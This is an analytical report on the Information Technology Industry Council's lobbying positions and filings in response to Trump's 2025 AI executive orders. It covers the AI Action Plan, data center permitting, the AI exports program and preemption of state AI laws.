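# How the Information Technology Industry Council responded to Trump's 2025 executive orders on AI

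## ITI and the AI policy it faced in January 2025

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a Washington trade association that lobbies for technology companies in the United States and abroad. It dates from 1916, and Jason Oxman led it in 2025 as president and chief executive. That year President Donald Trump set about replacing his predecessor's policy on artificial intelligence, largely through executive orders, which are written instructions from the president to federal agencies. Four of those orders bore directly on the business of ITI's members:

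- 23 January 2025, Executive Order 14179: a review of what agencies had done under President Joe Biden's AI order, and a call for an AI Action Plan.
- 23 July 2025, Executive Order 14318: faster federal permits for data centers.
- 23 July 2025, Executive Order 14319: two conditions, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the large language models that federal agencies buy.
- 23 July 2025, Executive Order 14320: federal support for "full-stack" exports, meaning bundles of American AI hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications.

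ITI had already taken positions on the Biden policy that these orders replaced, and those positions are the baseline for judging what it told the Trump administration.

### Whom ITI speaks for

ITI had 80 member companies when Trump returned to office. *Written Testimony of John Miller* (Miller, 2025) lists makers of hardware, chips and network equipment among them, as well as software, cloud, AI and consumer electronics firms. Miller, ITI's general counsel, added that six of the seven companies in the world that had reached a value of $1 trillion by 2024 were American technology companies and ITI members. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) names Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel as members, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) names OpenAI and Nvidia.

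Miller said ITI's members accounted for around 10% of US gross domestic product, nine million direct jobs and roughly 32% of the market value of the S&P 500. In a letter to congressional leaders that September, ITI (2025) gave nearly identical figures for the whole technology sector, citing studies of the sector. It is therefore safer to read Miller's figures as describing the sector rather than ITI's membership.

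ITI is also easy to confuse with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. The two are separate but have some ties. Oxman sits on ITIF's board, according to his biography at Nasscom, an Indian technology association. ITIF also lists "ITIC", almost certainly ITI, among the supporters that give it more than $10,000 a year.

ITI works by consensus. In a footnote to the September letter, it told Congress that the text reflected its members' collective opinions and "not the position of any one company". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, quit ITI in September 2026 because it supported three export-control bills that the association had urged Congress to strip from the annual defense bill. An ITI spokesperson told Axios that the group's stance was the "broad consensus position" of its membership. An ITI statement is therefore better evidence of what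 most members can accept than of what any one of them wants.

The subjects of the four orders closely match the members' commercial interests. Many members sell to government. Miller described members with customers "across all levels of government", and ITI has a public sector team that lobbies on federal, state and local procurement policy, according to *Information Technology Industry Council* by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. Rules about which AI models agencies may buy therefore affect some members' sales.

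Exports matter at least as much, especially to the chip companies. Oxman (2026) told a House subcommittee that sales outside the United States made up about three-quarters of the US semiconductor industry's total in 2023. The members' interest in data centers has reached its current scale more recently. ITI's September 2025 letter put AI investment at an estimated $2.9 trillion over three years and said its members were "helping drive" it, but that phrase is too loose to treat the sum as the members' own spending. In June 2026, Flynn (2026) told senators in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* that ITI had members at every layer of the industry, from chip designers and cloud providers to the leading AI laboratories.

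ITI's quickest way to press these interests is a press statement in Oxman's name. In December 2025 it used one to ask Trump and Congress for a national AI framework that would override state laws, as recorded in MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025). Its congressional testimony and written comments to agencies carry far more detail. ITI also signs joint letters with other associations, and their tone varies. In a March 2025 letter on trade, published by the Consumer Technology Association (2025), ITI and seven other groups complimented Trump on his discernment about trade-sensitive sectors before asking for a "comprehensive approach" to technology.

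During Trump's first term, ITI had been blunter. It and ten other associations, together representing thousands of government contractors, asked him to rescind an order on "race and sex stereotyping", according to NCTA's *Multi-Industry Coalition Calls for Combating Race and Sex Stereotyping Executive Order*. ITI could therefore oppose a Trump order in public, at least when the order affected its members' workplaces and a broad coalition opposed it.

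### What an executive order can and cannot do

A president can use an executive order to tell agencies what to study, what guidance to write, what to buy and how to use the powers Congress has already given them. An executive order cannot amend a statute or appropriate money. The last section of Trump's January order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), has standard language on these limits. It leaves each agency's legal authority intact, makes implementation subject to "applicable law" and available appropriations, and gives nobody a right to sue the government over the order.

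State law is a further limit. Ordinarily, only Congress or an agency acting under a federal statute can preempt, or override, a state's rules. When Trump later signed an order aimed at state AI laws, the law firm Gibson Dunn advised companies to keep complying with those laws for the time being. In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*, the firm wrote that Justice Department challenges to the state laws appeared unlikely to succeed.

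Even within those limits, an order can affect a great deal of business. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, described the impact of Biden's AI order as limited to the agencies' power to "lead by example through procurement and research". But procurement matters a great deal to companies that sell software to those agencies. The description also leaves out the part of the order that worried ITI most, in which Biden used an existing statute to impose a duty on private companies.

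### The Biden AI order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Its eight principles covered safety, competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI and international leadership. In testimony to a House committee, Goodloe (2023) counted more than 40 federal entities with tasks under the order. Much of this work was writing guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, had 270 days to write a generative AI companion to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, along with guidelines for red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

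The strictest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Biden told the Commerce Department to use it to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Helping a non-expert make a biological weapon is one such task. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests.

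Until Commerce could write its own technical criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The interim threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with the machines in one data center and connected by fast links. A cluster running at exactly that capacity would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. ITI members that bought chips, owned data centers, provided cloud services or developed AI could all expect to file reports.

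### ITI's response in 2023

The technology industry mostly welcomed the order. Axios (2023) reported that tech groups "lined up to praise" it. The vocal exception was NetChoice, a trade group hostile to regulation, whose vice president Carl Szabo called the order a "red tape wish list". Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice and to groups that welcomed the order, which is another reason to be careful about inferring a company's views from its trade associations. The White House (2023) published a long list of endorsements, including ones from Microsoft, Adobe and the US Chamber of Commerce. ITI's absence from that list is only weak evidence of its position.

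A search found no ITI press release on the October 2023 order. Two days after the signing, Oxman gave a written statement to a Senate forum on AI that did not mention the order. But Oxman (2023), in *Written Statement of Jason Oxman*, set out the approach ITI would apply to it: regulate particular high-impact uses, check first whether existing law covers the risk, and avoid labeling whole classes of technology or sectors as dangerous.

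ITI's fullest available response came on 14 November 2023, when Courtney Lang, its vice president for policy on trust, data and technology, testified to a House subcommittee. Lang opened with qualified support. ITI was glad that the administration had "attempted to balance" innovation and accountability, and she thought recent debate had leaned too far toward accountability. Lang (2023), in *Written Testimony of Courtney Lang*, backed several specific measures:

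- a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which was to open federal computing and data to researchers
- a Defense and Homeland Security project to find flaws in government software with AI
- the order's commitment to American leadership abroad
- NIST's assignments on generative AI, auditing and red-teaming, which Lang called "critical" to putting risk management into practice

She also preferred the order's reliance on agencies to deal with AI in their own sectors over a single set of rules for everyone.

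Lang objected to the mandatory part. She questioned using the Defense Production Act to require disclosure, since the reports might contain sensitive or proprietary information. She asked who inside Commerce would collect them, for what purpose, and how the department would protect them. She also doubted the computing threshold, writing that it was "not clear to us that compute power is necessarily an indicator of risk", and asked Commerce to specify which risks the reporting requirement was meant to address.

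The second objection has some force, but it applies to only part of the design. Biden's definition of a dual-use model was based on dangerous abilities as well as size. The computing figure was meant to trigger reporting only until Commerce wrote something better. It also has a practical advantage that Lang did not discuss: a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, whereas dangerous abilities may show up only in tests afterward. Her questions about confidentiality are harder to answer from the order's text, which describes in much more detail what companies must hand over than what the government would do with it.

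Gordon Bitko, from ITI's public sector side, also complained about the amount of detail. He told Federal News Network that the order and the White House budget office's guidance to agencies contained "an awful lot of specificity", more than agencies normally get on a technology question. He attributed much of this to perceptions of the risks in how people might use AI.

None of this was a call for repeal. In 2023, ITI supported the voluntary and research-oriented parts of the order and wanted the compulsory part narrowed or at least explained. Welcoming the end of the reporting duty in 2025 would be consistent with that position, but indifference to what happened to NIST's work would be a change.

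### How comments reach an agency

Lang's testimony could not change the order, but agencies still had to turn its instructions into guidance, and ITI could try to influence that guidance more directly. Before acting, an agency often publishes a request for information, which is a notice that lists questions and sets a deadline for written answers from anyone who wants to respond. Agency staff read the answers before drafting, but they don't have to adopt any of them.

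The procedure suits a trade association. A president may order NIST to write red-teaming guidelines without specifying what counts as red-teaming, who should do it, or how much of it a low-risk product needs. Those details determine what compliance costs, and ITI's specialist staff can propose answers on behalf of 80 companies.

When NIST asked for comments on its tasks under the Biden order, ITI sent recommendations that Potomac Officers Club's *ITI Responds to NIST's Call for Safe AI Development, Use Recommendations* summarizes. ITI asked NIST to work with foreign partners on a risk framework for generative AI, to scale evaluation and auditing to the risk involved, to study red-teaming further, and to keep its approach to authenticating content flexible. It also asked NIST to consider the separate roles of developers, who build a model, and deployers, who use it. Oxman had urged the same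 distinction at a Senate forum in November, arguing that a developer often cannot know what a customer will do with a model.

Filings of this kind show what ITI wanted more fully than its press statements do, but they are weaker evidence of its influence. Many organizations answer the same notice, often with similar requests, so a match between ITI's comments and the final text does not show that ITI shaped the text. The Trump administration continued to use the procedure, and ITI continued to respond. *ITI Responds to White House AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI* (Edwards, 2025) reports one filing with the White House science office in May 2025, and *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation* (Smith, 2025) reports another in October.

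### The revocation of 20 January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), a general rescission order not specific to AI. He later wrote in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* that it had revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. His notice to Congress, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), confirms the date and the order used. Accounts of January 2025 often conflate this order with another.

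Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January. It is easily mistaken for the order that revoked Executive Order 14110, because its opening section says that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But a later section refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which Trump had revoked three days earlier.

The first order withdrew Biden's instructions to the agencies, but it did not automatically cancel the guidance, memoranda and other actions that agencies had already produced under those instructions. In the second order, Trump told officials to review that material, identify whatever conflicted with his new policy, and suspend, revise or rescind it as the law allowed. The review covered both the NIST work that ITI had supported and the reporting duty that it had questioned.

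## The January 2025 order and ITI's requests for the AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179, which fills less than two pages of the Federal Register, orders a review of Biden-era actions, states its policy in one sentence, and sets a deadline for an AI Action Plan. The plan was the most important part for ITI because the White House asked the public what to put in it.

### What Trump ordered

The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes it government policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order takes its definition of AI from an existing statute but does not define dominance. Its opening section also calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but the rest of the order does not put this into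 effect. Trump returned to the subject in a separate order in July.

The dominance policy was also the standard for reviewing actions taken under the Biden AI order. Three White House officials (the science adviser, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser) were to conduct the review with the agencies. Because an agency usually cannot repeal a formal regulation quickly, Trump told agencies to grant every exemption a rule already permitted until they had finished changing or withdrawing it. These exemptions offered companies the quickest relief. Trump told the officials to start the review immediately but set no deadline and did not require them to publish their findings.

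The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 60 days to revise memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18, in which the Biden administration had told agencies how to use and buy AI. ITI members that sell to the government had an interest in the revisions.

The action plan was due in 180 days, on 22 July 2025. The same three officials were to write it, in coordination with OMB, the president's economic and domestic policy advisers, and any agencies they thought relevant. Trump's only instruction about its contents was that the plan should achieve the dominance policy, which left much of it open to debate by outsiders.

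On the day of the signing, Axios' *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders* (2025) noted that industry had been asking the government to focus on specific risks and to assess how existing laws applied to AI. Oxman had made both requests on ITI's behalf in 2023. The January order granted neither request, and Trump had begun to undo Biden's approach but had not yet chosen a replacement.

### ITI's filing of March 2025

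A search found no ITI statement on the January order, so it is unclear whether ITI praised it when Trump signed it. In a letter of 12 March 2025, published by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025), a coalition of business associations told Trump that they "applaud the issuance" of the order.

The earliest response on record from ITI alone is its answer to the request for information about the plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) published the request on 6 February and took comments until 15 March. According to *Comments Received in Response to*, the NITRD coordinating office's page of responses, one stated aim of the plan was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private AI innovation, which suited ITI's preference for lighter rules.

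MeriTalk's *Tech Leaders Tell Trump to Keep AI Regulations Light* describes ITI's filing and one from the Alliance for Digital Innovation (ADI), another technology group. The article wrongly names OMB as the recipient. OMB was separately revising its two memoranda at the time.

Both groups praised the administration's commitment to a largely deregulatory approach. But ITI also wanted a "holistic framework to support both innovation and investment", and it wanted Congress to help build one. It warned that without federal regulation, "a tidal wave of state legislative activity" could undermine the administration's goals. If Trump removed federal requirements and the states then wrote their own, companies might end up with more rules than before, and Trump could not override state law by executive order.

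ITI was therefore asking for both a federal standard and preemption of state law by that standard. Congress could instead block state laws without replacing them, or pass a federal standard and let states go beyond it. Much of the later fight was over those alternatives.

In March 2025, most of the expected state AI laws had not yet been passed. MeriTalk mentioned laws in Colorado and Utah and called them "narrowly tailored", but Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) later described Colorado's act as comprehensive.

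The rest of the filing was more practical:

- **Procurement.** ITI and ADI both wanted simpler purchasing, so that agencies could adopt new AI products sooner and newer suppliers could compete. The more specific proposals, such as using micro-purchases, came from ADI.
- **Workforce.** ITI asked for support for AI education and reskilling, incentives for companies to develop AI talent, and closer cooperation between universities, industry and government.
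- **Federal data.** Both groups wanted better access to government datasets. They suggested digitizing records and standardizing formats, with protections for privacy.
- **Cyber defense.** ITI recommended AI tools to detect attacks, including attacks that themselves use AI. It also wanted support for cryptography and secure training methods, to protect AI models from people trying to manipulate them.

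Most items on this list are requests for the federal government to do more. Digitizing records and retraining workers cost money, and incentives for companies usually do too. ITI's enthusiasm for deregulation was sincere enough, but its members also wanted federal action.

### What ITI wanted to keep

NITRD NCO (2025), the office that coordinates federal computing research, asked for ideas for a new national plan for AI research and development over the next three to five years. ITI announced its response on 29 May, the day comments closed.

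According to Edwards, ITI urged long-term investment in AI research, including basic science, with particular emphasis on agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. It wanted government and industry to develop standards for how agents communicate with each other, secure designs for building them, and model architectures that would help developers identify threats that arise when several agents work together. ITI also asked for continued research into red-teaming and machine learning that protects privacy.

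Several of ITI's requests were for efforts that predated Trump's return to office. It supported adoption of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, continued American participation in international standards bodies, cooperation through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and investment in the National AI Research Resource. Lang had backed NIST's work and the research resource in 2023. ITI made these requests even though the January order had put NIST's work under the Biden AI order up for review.

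### The requests and the plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The 28-page plan contains more than 90 federal actions, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, and groups them under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. *AI in every home*, an analysis from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, notes that the plan has no force of law and no direct authority over what agencies do.

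The AI Action Plan reflected ITI's requests on workers and data. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan* lists worker training and the wider distribution of datasets among the plan's main subjects. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also found that the plan supports better datasets and the evaluation of AI systems. The support for evaluation is close to ITI's May request for testing standards and benchmarks.

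The AI Action Plan matches ITI's requests less closely on cyber defense. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* describes recommendations for AI incident response plans and for updating the federal cybersecurity agency's playbooks to account for AI. These recommendations deal mainly with responding to incidents, whereas ITI had put more emphasis on detecting attacks and building models that resist them.

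ITI had asked for a faster route to federal contracts, and the result was mixed for its members. The White House encouraged agencies to adopt AI, as ITI wanted. But Latham & Watkins expected the plan, if implemented, to impose "substantive new obligations" on developers and deployers, especially federal contractors. Some of those obligations concern what models may output, and Trump set them out in a separate order the same day.

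ITI had asked the government to back adoption of the NIST framework, whereas the White House recommended revising it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That recommendation is compatible with continued use of the framework, and ITI had not asked the government to keep the text unchanged. Still, companies that had built their risk procedures around the existing text would have to check what changed.

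The largest gap was preemption, because the plan could not override state laws. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) instead told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding. That might discourage a state from passing a strict law, but companies would still have to obey any law it passed. The American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* reached a similar conclusion about the plan as a whole, calling its proposals to protect AI innovation unenforceable unless Congress acted.

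### Did industry write the plan?

Critics, including the AI Now Institute, a research group opposed to the technology industry's power, said that industry had written the plan. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, did say that many core principles of the Chamber's March submission were in the final text. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of endorsements, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its response to the request for information.

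These statements show that the plan overlapped with the organizations' proposals, which is weak evidence of influence. Trump had set the direction in January, before anyone filed a comment. OSTP then received thousands of comments, and NITRD published 10,068 of them. Almost any plan would have matched many of them, particularly on popular subjects such as worker training. The Chamber and Anthropic also had reasons to present the plan as a success for their own proposals, though Anthropic attributed the match to a "shared understanding" and did not say that it had changed anyone's mind.

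ITI's filings contain no unusual idea that appeared there first and then in the plan, and no record of officials dropping a position after a company objected. Either would be stronger evidence of influence. Other associations made most of the same requests. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* found that several companies and industry groups asked for federal legislation before a patchwork of state laws could develop. On preemption, the request ITI had argued for most urgently, the White House offered much less than ITI wanted.

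The industry's disappointments don't rule out great influence over the plan, since an influential industry can still lose some arguments. The narrower criticism that the White House was unusually eager to hear businesses' complaints is better supported. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Seeks Industry Input on Laws and Rules* (2025), the plan's first recommendation was that OSTP ask "businesses and the public at large" which federal regulations were holding back AI. Anyone could answer, but the question invited evidence of the burdens regulations imposed rather than the harms they prevented.

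Dozens of privacy and AI safety groups signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan" before the White House released its own plan. Their statement shows how little they trusted the process, but because it came first, it can't establish who drafted the White House plan.

### The October 2025 filing

OSTP acted on that first recommendation on 26 September, when it asked for examples of federal rules, guidance and procedures that "unnecessarily hinder" the development or use of AI, with answers due by 27 October (OSTP, 2025).

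ITI's reply, as Smith reported it, was more specific than its March filing. It identified gaps or outdated policy in data access, privacy enforcement, intellectual property, and the approval and reimbursement of medical devices. It asked for faster approval of commercial AI tools as part of the overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing. It also wanted updates to FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for federal use, and to the Defense Department's framework for managing security risk.

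ITI's list of regulatory obstacles included the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made under Biden, although no law obliged the companies to keep them. ITI suggested revisiting the commitments and gave consistency with the AI Action Plan as its reason.

The request concerned federal rules, but ITI also used its response to argue against state rules. It said states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, causing "regulatory fragmentation" and raising compliance costs. It again asked the administration to work with Congress on a risk-based federal standard that would preempt state law.

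That figure counts bills introduced, but companies have to comply only with those that pass. Many of the bills also have little to do with private developers. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) counted about 250 bills in 2025 on government use of AI. A smaller number of conflicting laws could still be expensive for a company operating nationwide, but ITI would have made that point better by listing actual conflicts than by citing the total.

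### The December order and preemption since

By then Congress had rejected one version of preemption. In mid-2025 the House passed a 10-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. On 20 November, Republicans tried to add a preemption provision to the annual defense bill, which did not produce a preemption law either. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, called the attempt last-minute and noted that nobody had yet published the provision's text.

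In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). He then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, aiming for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework" (quoted in Mayer Brown, *President Trump Issues Executive Order*, 2025). He told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and to use federal funding as pressure, with exemptions for some kinds of law. He also called for a draft of the national framework.

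On 10 December, the day before Trump signed the order, MLex published a statement in which ITI's Oxman urged both Trump and Congress to establish a "clear, preemptive national framework" so that businesses would not have to navigate "fifty different regulatory regimes". The statement did not endorse the method Trump chose. The order could start lawsuits and put pressure on states, but it could not create the standard that ITI had been requesting since March. A search found no ITI statement on the order after Trump signed it. TechNet, another technology association, called the order "an important step" toward clear and consistent rules.

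The White House released its draft framework on 20 March 2026, and debate returned to Congress. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that the bill would also write existing federal AI programs into law. The draft was much closer to ITI's idea than the moratorium was, because it paired preemption with federal rules. However, the time limit would have given companies only temporary relief, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

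A week later, Flynn testified for ITI before the Senate Banking Committee but did not endorse the draft, and his written testimony never mentioned preemption. He asked Congress to codify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that assesses advanced models, and to increase its funding. He also warned that rules for AI models would affect cloud providers, data center plans and demand for chips. His silence on state law probably reflects the hearing's subject and his job in economic security policy more than any change of mind at ITI.

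As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted general preemption of state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that technology companies had lost the preemption fight in the Senate and in Connecticut. It also reported that Congress was weighing a "floor", a federal minimum that states may exceed, which could leave companies facing both a new federal standard and stricter state laws. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still divided over preemption on 2 December.

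Five days later, with a new Congress about to take office, ITI (2026) offered Congress a federal safety framework for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and called it a "unified regulatory approach". This was a shift from 2023, when the association had questioned whether the government should single out large models for mandatory reporting.

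## Data centers and exports in the July 2025 orders

ITI's public response to the July 2025 announcements was a four-sentence statement from Oxman, which the White House published the next day in its collection of endorsements. Oxman called the AI Action Plan a "blueprint to usher in a new era of U.S. AI dominance". He praised its emphasis on energy and infrastructure for AI, its support for exporting the full stack of American AI to partners and allies, and its push for wider adoption in government and business. He also asked policymakers to invest in modernizing government technology, which would mean more sales for ITI members that supply federal agencies, and to draw on industry's "deep expertise" as agencies carried out the plan.

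Oxman was commenting on the plan as a whole. He did not name any of the three orders Trump signed that day or mention ideological bias in AI. A search found no separate ITI statement on the data center order or the export order. Oxman's praise covers the aims of both, so it's fair to assume that ITI liked those aims, but he did not address the details. Flynn's Senate testimony eleven months later gave the fullest account of what ITI wanted on permits, power and exports.

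Other associations in the same collection had different priorities. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, wrote mostly about AI skills, standards and government purchasing. It briefly mentioned energy but not exports. NetChoice called the difference between Trump and Biden "night and day", a comparison that Oxman avoided. ITI's broader membership probably explains why Oxman put energy and foreign sales first.

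### Faster permits for data centers

Executive Order 14318 covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of electricity. A facility drawing that much all year uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes. Projects to build the power lines, turbines and other equipment that such data centers rely on can also qualify, for example if the sponsor has committed at least $500 million.

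Much of the order concerns environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, including many permits and some funding decisions, before taking them. A categorical exclusion lets an agency skip the detailed study for a type of action that normally has no significant effect. According to the American Public Power Association, Trump gave agencies ten days to report their existing exclusions to the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews. He also told the council to work with the agencies on new exclusions for data centers and supporting infrastructure.

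Federal financial support can also trigger a review, but Trump told agencies to presume that support worth less than 50% of a project's cost gives the government too little control to require one. A $2 billion data center could receive $900 million in federal loans without the loans alone triggering a review, though a federal permit or a lease of federal land still might trigger one.

Besides quicker permits, the order provides for financial support and the use of federal land, according to White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*. Biden had also told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites for data centers, in Executive Order 14141, signed on 14 January 2025, but he expected developers to bring enough new clean power to run the data centers. Trump revoked that order and kept the idea of using federal land, but dropped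 the clean power condition.

The Energy Department named four of its sites for data centers on 24 July 2025, the day after Trump signed his order. It had started looking that spring, so the order can't have prompted the search. ITI's later testimony is only indirect evidence about the order's effect on permit times. In June 2026, Flynn told senators that permitting reform was "urgently needed" and that even "shovel-ready projects can face years of delay", but he did not mention the order.

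ITI evidently still thought permits were too slow, but Trump could not remove all of the delay by executive order. Only Congress can amend the environmental statutes, states approve most new power lines, and local governments control zoning. So Flynn asked Congress for a comprehensive permitting law.

### ITI's requests on power

Flynn based his case for reform on electricity, warning that a lack of power could delay data center construction. He said the United States would receive 40% (about $2.8 trillion) of the $7 trillion that companies would invest in data centers worldwide over the next four years. He said China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than a third of the US grid's capacity.

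Flynn took the Chinese figure from a letter by OpenAI, an ITI member. The figure measures maximum output, but most of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which on average produce well below their maximum. China would still be far ahead on new supply after any reasonable correction.

He wanted public investment in power generation, transmission and technology that lets existing power lines carry more electricity. He endorsed the High-Capacity Grid Act, the REWIRE Act and the Liquid Cooling for AI Act. He also asked Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories beyond its 31 December 2026 deadline, partly because permitting reviews can delay construction.

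Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made the main objection to faster permits. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*, Public Citizen advocate J.B. Branch warned that bypassing environmental review would undermine impact assessments and community participation. He called the administration's policy a "billion-dollar giveaway to Big Tech".

The White House answered, in a passage of the AI Action Plan that White & Case quoted, that existing rules make it "almost impossible to build" such infrastructure. That is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of billions of dollars that ITI's members were already investing. Flynn's argument is more modest and more convincing. He said that delays raise costs for consumers and businesses and make the grid less reliable.

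Neither reply fully answers Branch's point about participation. A categorical exclusion is easy to defend for new equipment at an existing site, where the effects are small and predictable. It is much harder to defend for a new data center campus with its own gas turbines, because the harm depends on the location, and nearby residents may know things about it that the agency doesn't.

### How the exports program works

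In Executive Order 14320, Trump set out to spread American AI abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from US adversaries. The Commerce Department's notice in the Federal Register explains the procedure:

1. Commerce invites proposals from consortia led by industry.
2. Each consortium offers a full-stack package, names its target countries or regions, explains who will build, own and operate the data centers, and lists the federal support it wants.
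3. Commerce selects packages in consultation with the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office.
4. A group chaired by the secretary of state coordinates federal support, which can include loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

Export controls apply throughout. A consortium must comply with them in its proposal, and selection does not exempt it from any license requirement.

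The full stack has five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The hardware layer also covers storage, networking and cloud services.

Commerce announced the program on 21 October 2025 and published a request for information a week later. Its 28 questions included whether to expand the definition of the stack, when to let foreign companies join, and which kinds of federal support would be most useful.

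### A request that Commerce granted

ITI's best-documented success with either order was getting more time for public comments. Commerce had set a deadline of 28 November, the day after Thanksgiving. On 7 November, ITI and 13 other groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for 15 more days, until 13 December. The Consumer Technology Association published their letter as *Request for Extension of Comment Deadline* (2025). The signatories praised the program, noted that many people would be away for the holiday, and said they needed time to consult their members and others on the wide range of questions.

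The Commerce Department extended the deadline in response to "Industry Requests", according to the headline of the 17 November announcement in the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*.

The extension is much better evidence of influence than the overlap between ITI's filings and the AI Action Plan. The groups made a specific request, and Commerce granted it ten days later, citing industry's requests as the reason. But ITI was one of 14 signatories, so its own contribution is unclear, and a two-week extension was a small concession for Commerce.

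At least two of the signatories used the extra time to comment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025) is dated 11 December, and NFTC filed its comments (2025) a day later. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) also sent comments. The Commerce Department received 238 comments in all. A search found none from ITI, though it may have filed some.

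The available comments differ on how much the government should organize. NFTC wanted Commerce to promote components and AI services as part of the stack. ITIF's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) urged Commerce to expand exports and not "gatekeep" them, noting that companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia already had large full-stack projects abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended in *America's AI Exports Program* that American companies without foreign partners should not have to form a consortium. None of these positions, including ITIF's, can be attributed to ITI.

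### The rules for packages, and ITI's views

The Commerce Department opened applications on 1 April 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited standing teams of companies to offer complete packages, without requiring them to have a buyer. A consortium had to cover all five layers, even if some customers later bought only a few.

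Flynn described the stack to senators in June, while applications were open. His version had five layers, as Commerce's did, but ITI counts energy sources as part of infrastructure. Commerce did not list energy in any layer and let applicants discuss it as an optional extra. The difference matters in countries with unreliable grids, where a buyer may need a power supply before it can use a data center. ITI also treats security and governance as part of every layer, whereas Commerce makes security a separate layer.

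Commerce would presume that a package had enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware came from US manufacturing, but it could still accept a package that fell short or reject one that met the threshold. Foreign companies could join a consortium but not lead one, and companies controlled from "countries of concern" could not take part. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" could provide most of the hardware or the AI models, but only in a package for its home country.

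Flynn took no position on the 51% figure in his testimony. He emphasized that American AI depends on global supply chains and asked the government to work with allies to secure and diversify them. A strict content rule would be awkward for ITI because many advanced chips designed by American companies are made in Taiwan, many of them by TSMC, which Flynn cited as an example of member investment. Commerce's flexibility may have prevented a dispute among ITI's members.

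ITI was more outspoken about export licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, had a growing backlog of license applications. Flynn warned that delays, "whether actual or perceived", could make foreign customers reconsider buying American. He supported raising the bureau's budget by $215 million, an increase he put at 90%, and backed five bills to improve its licensing and enforcement.

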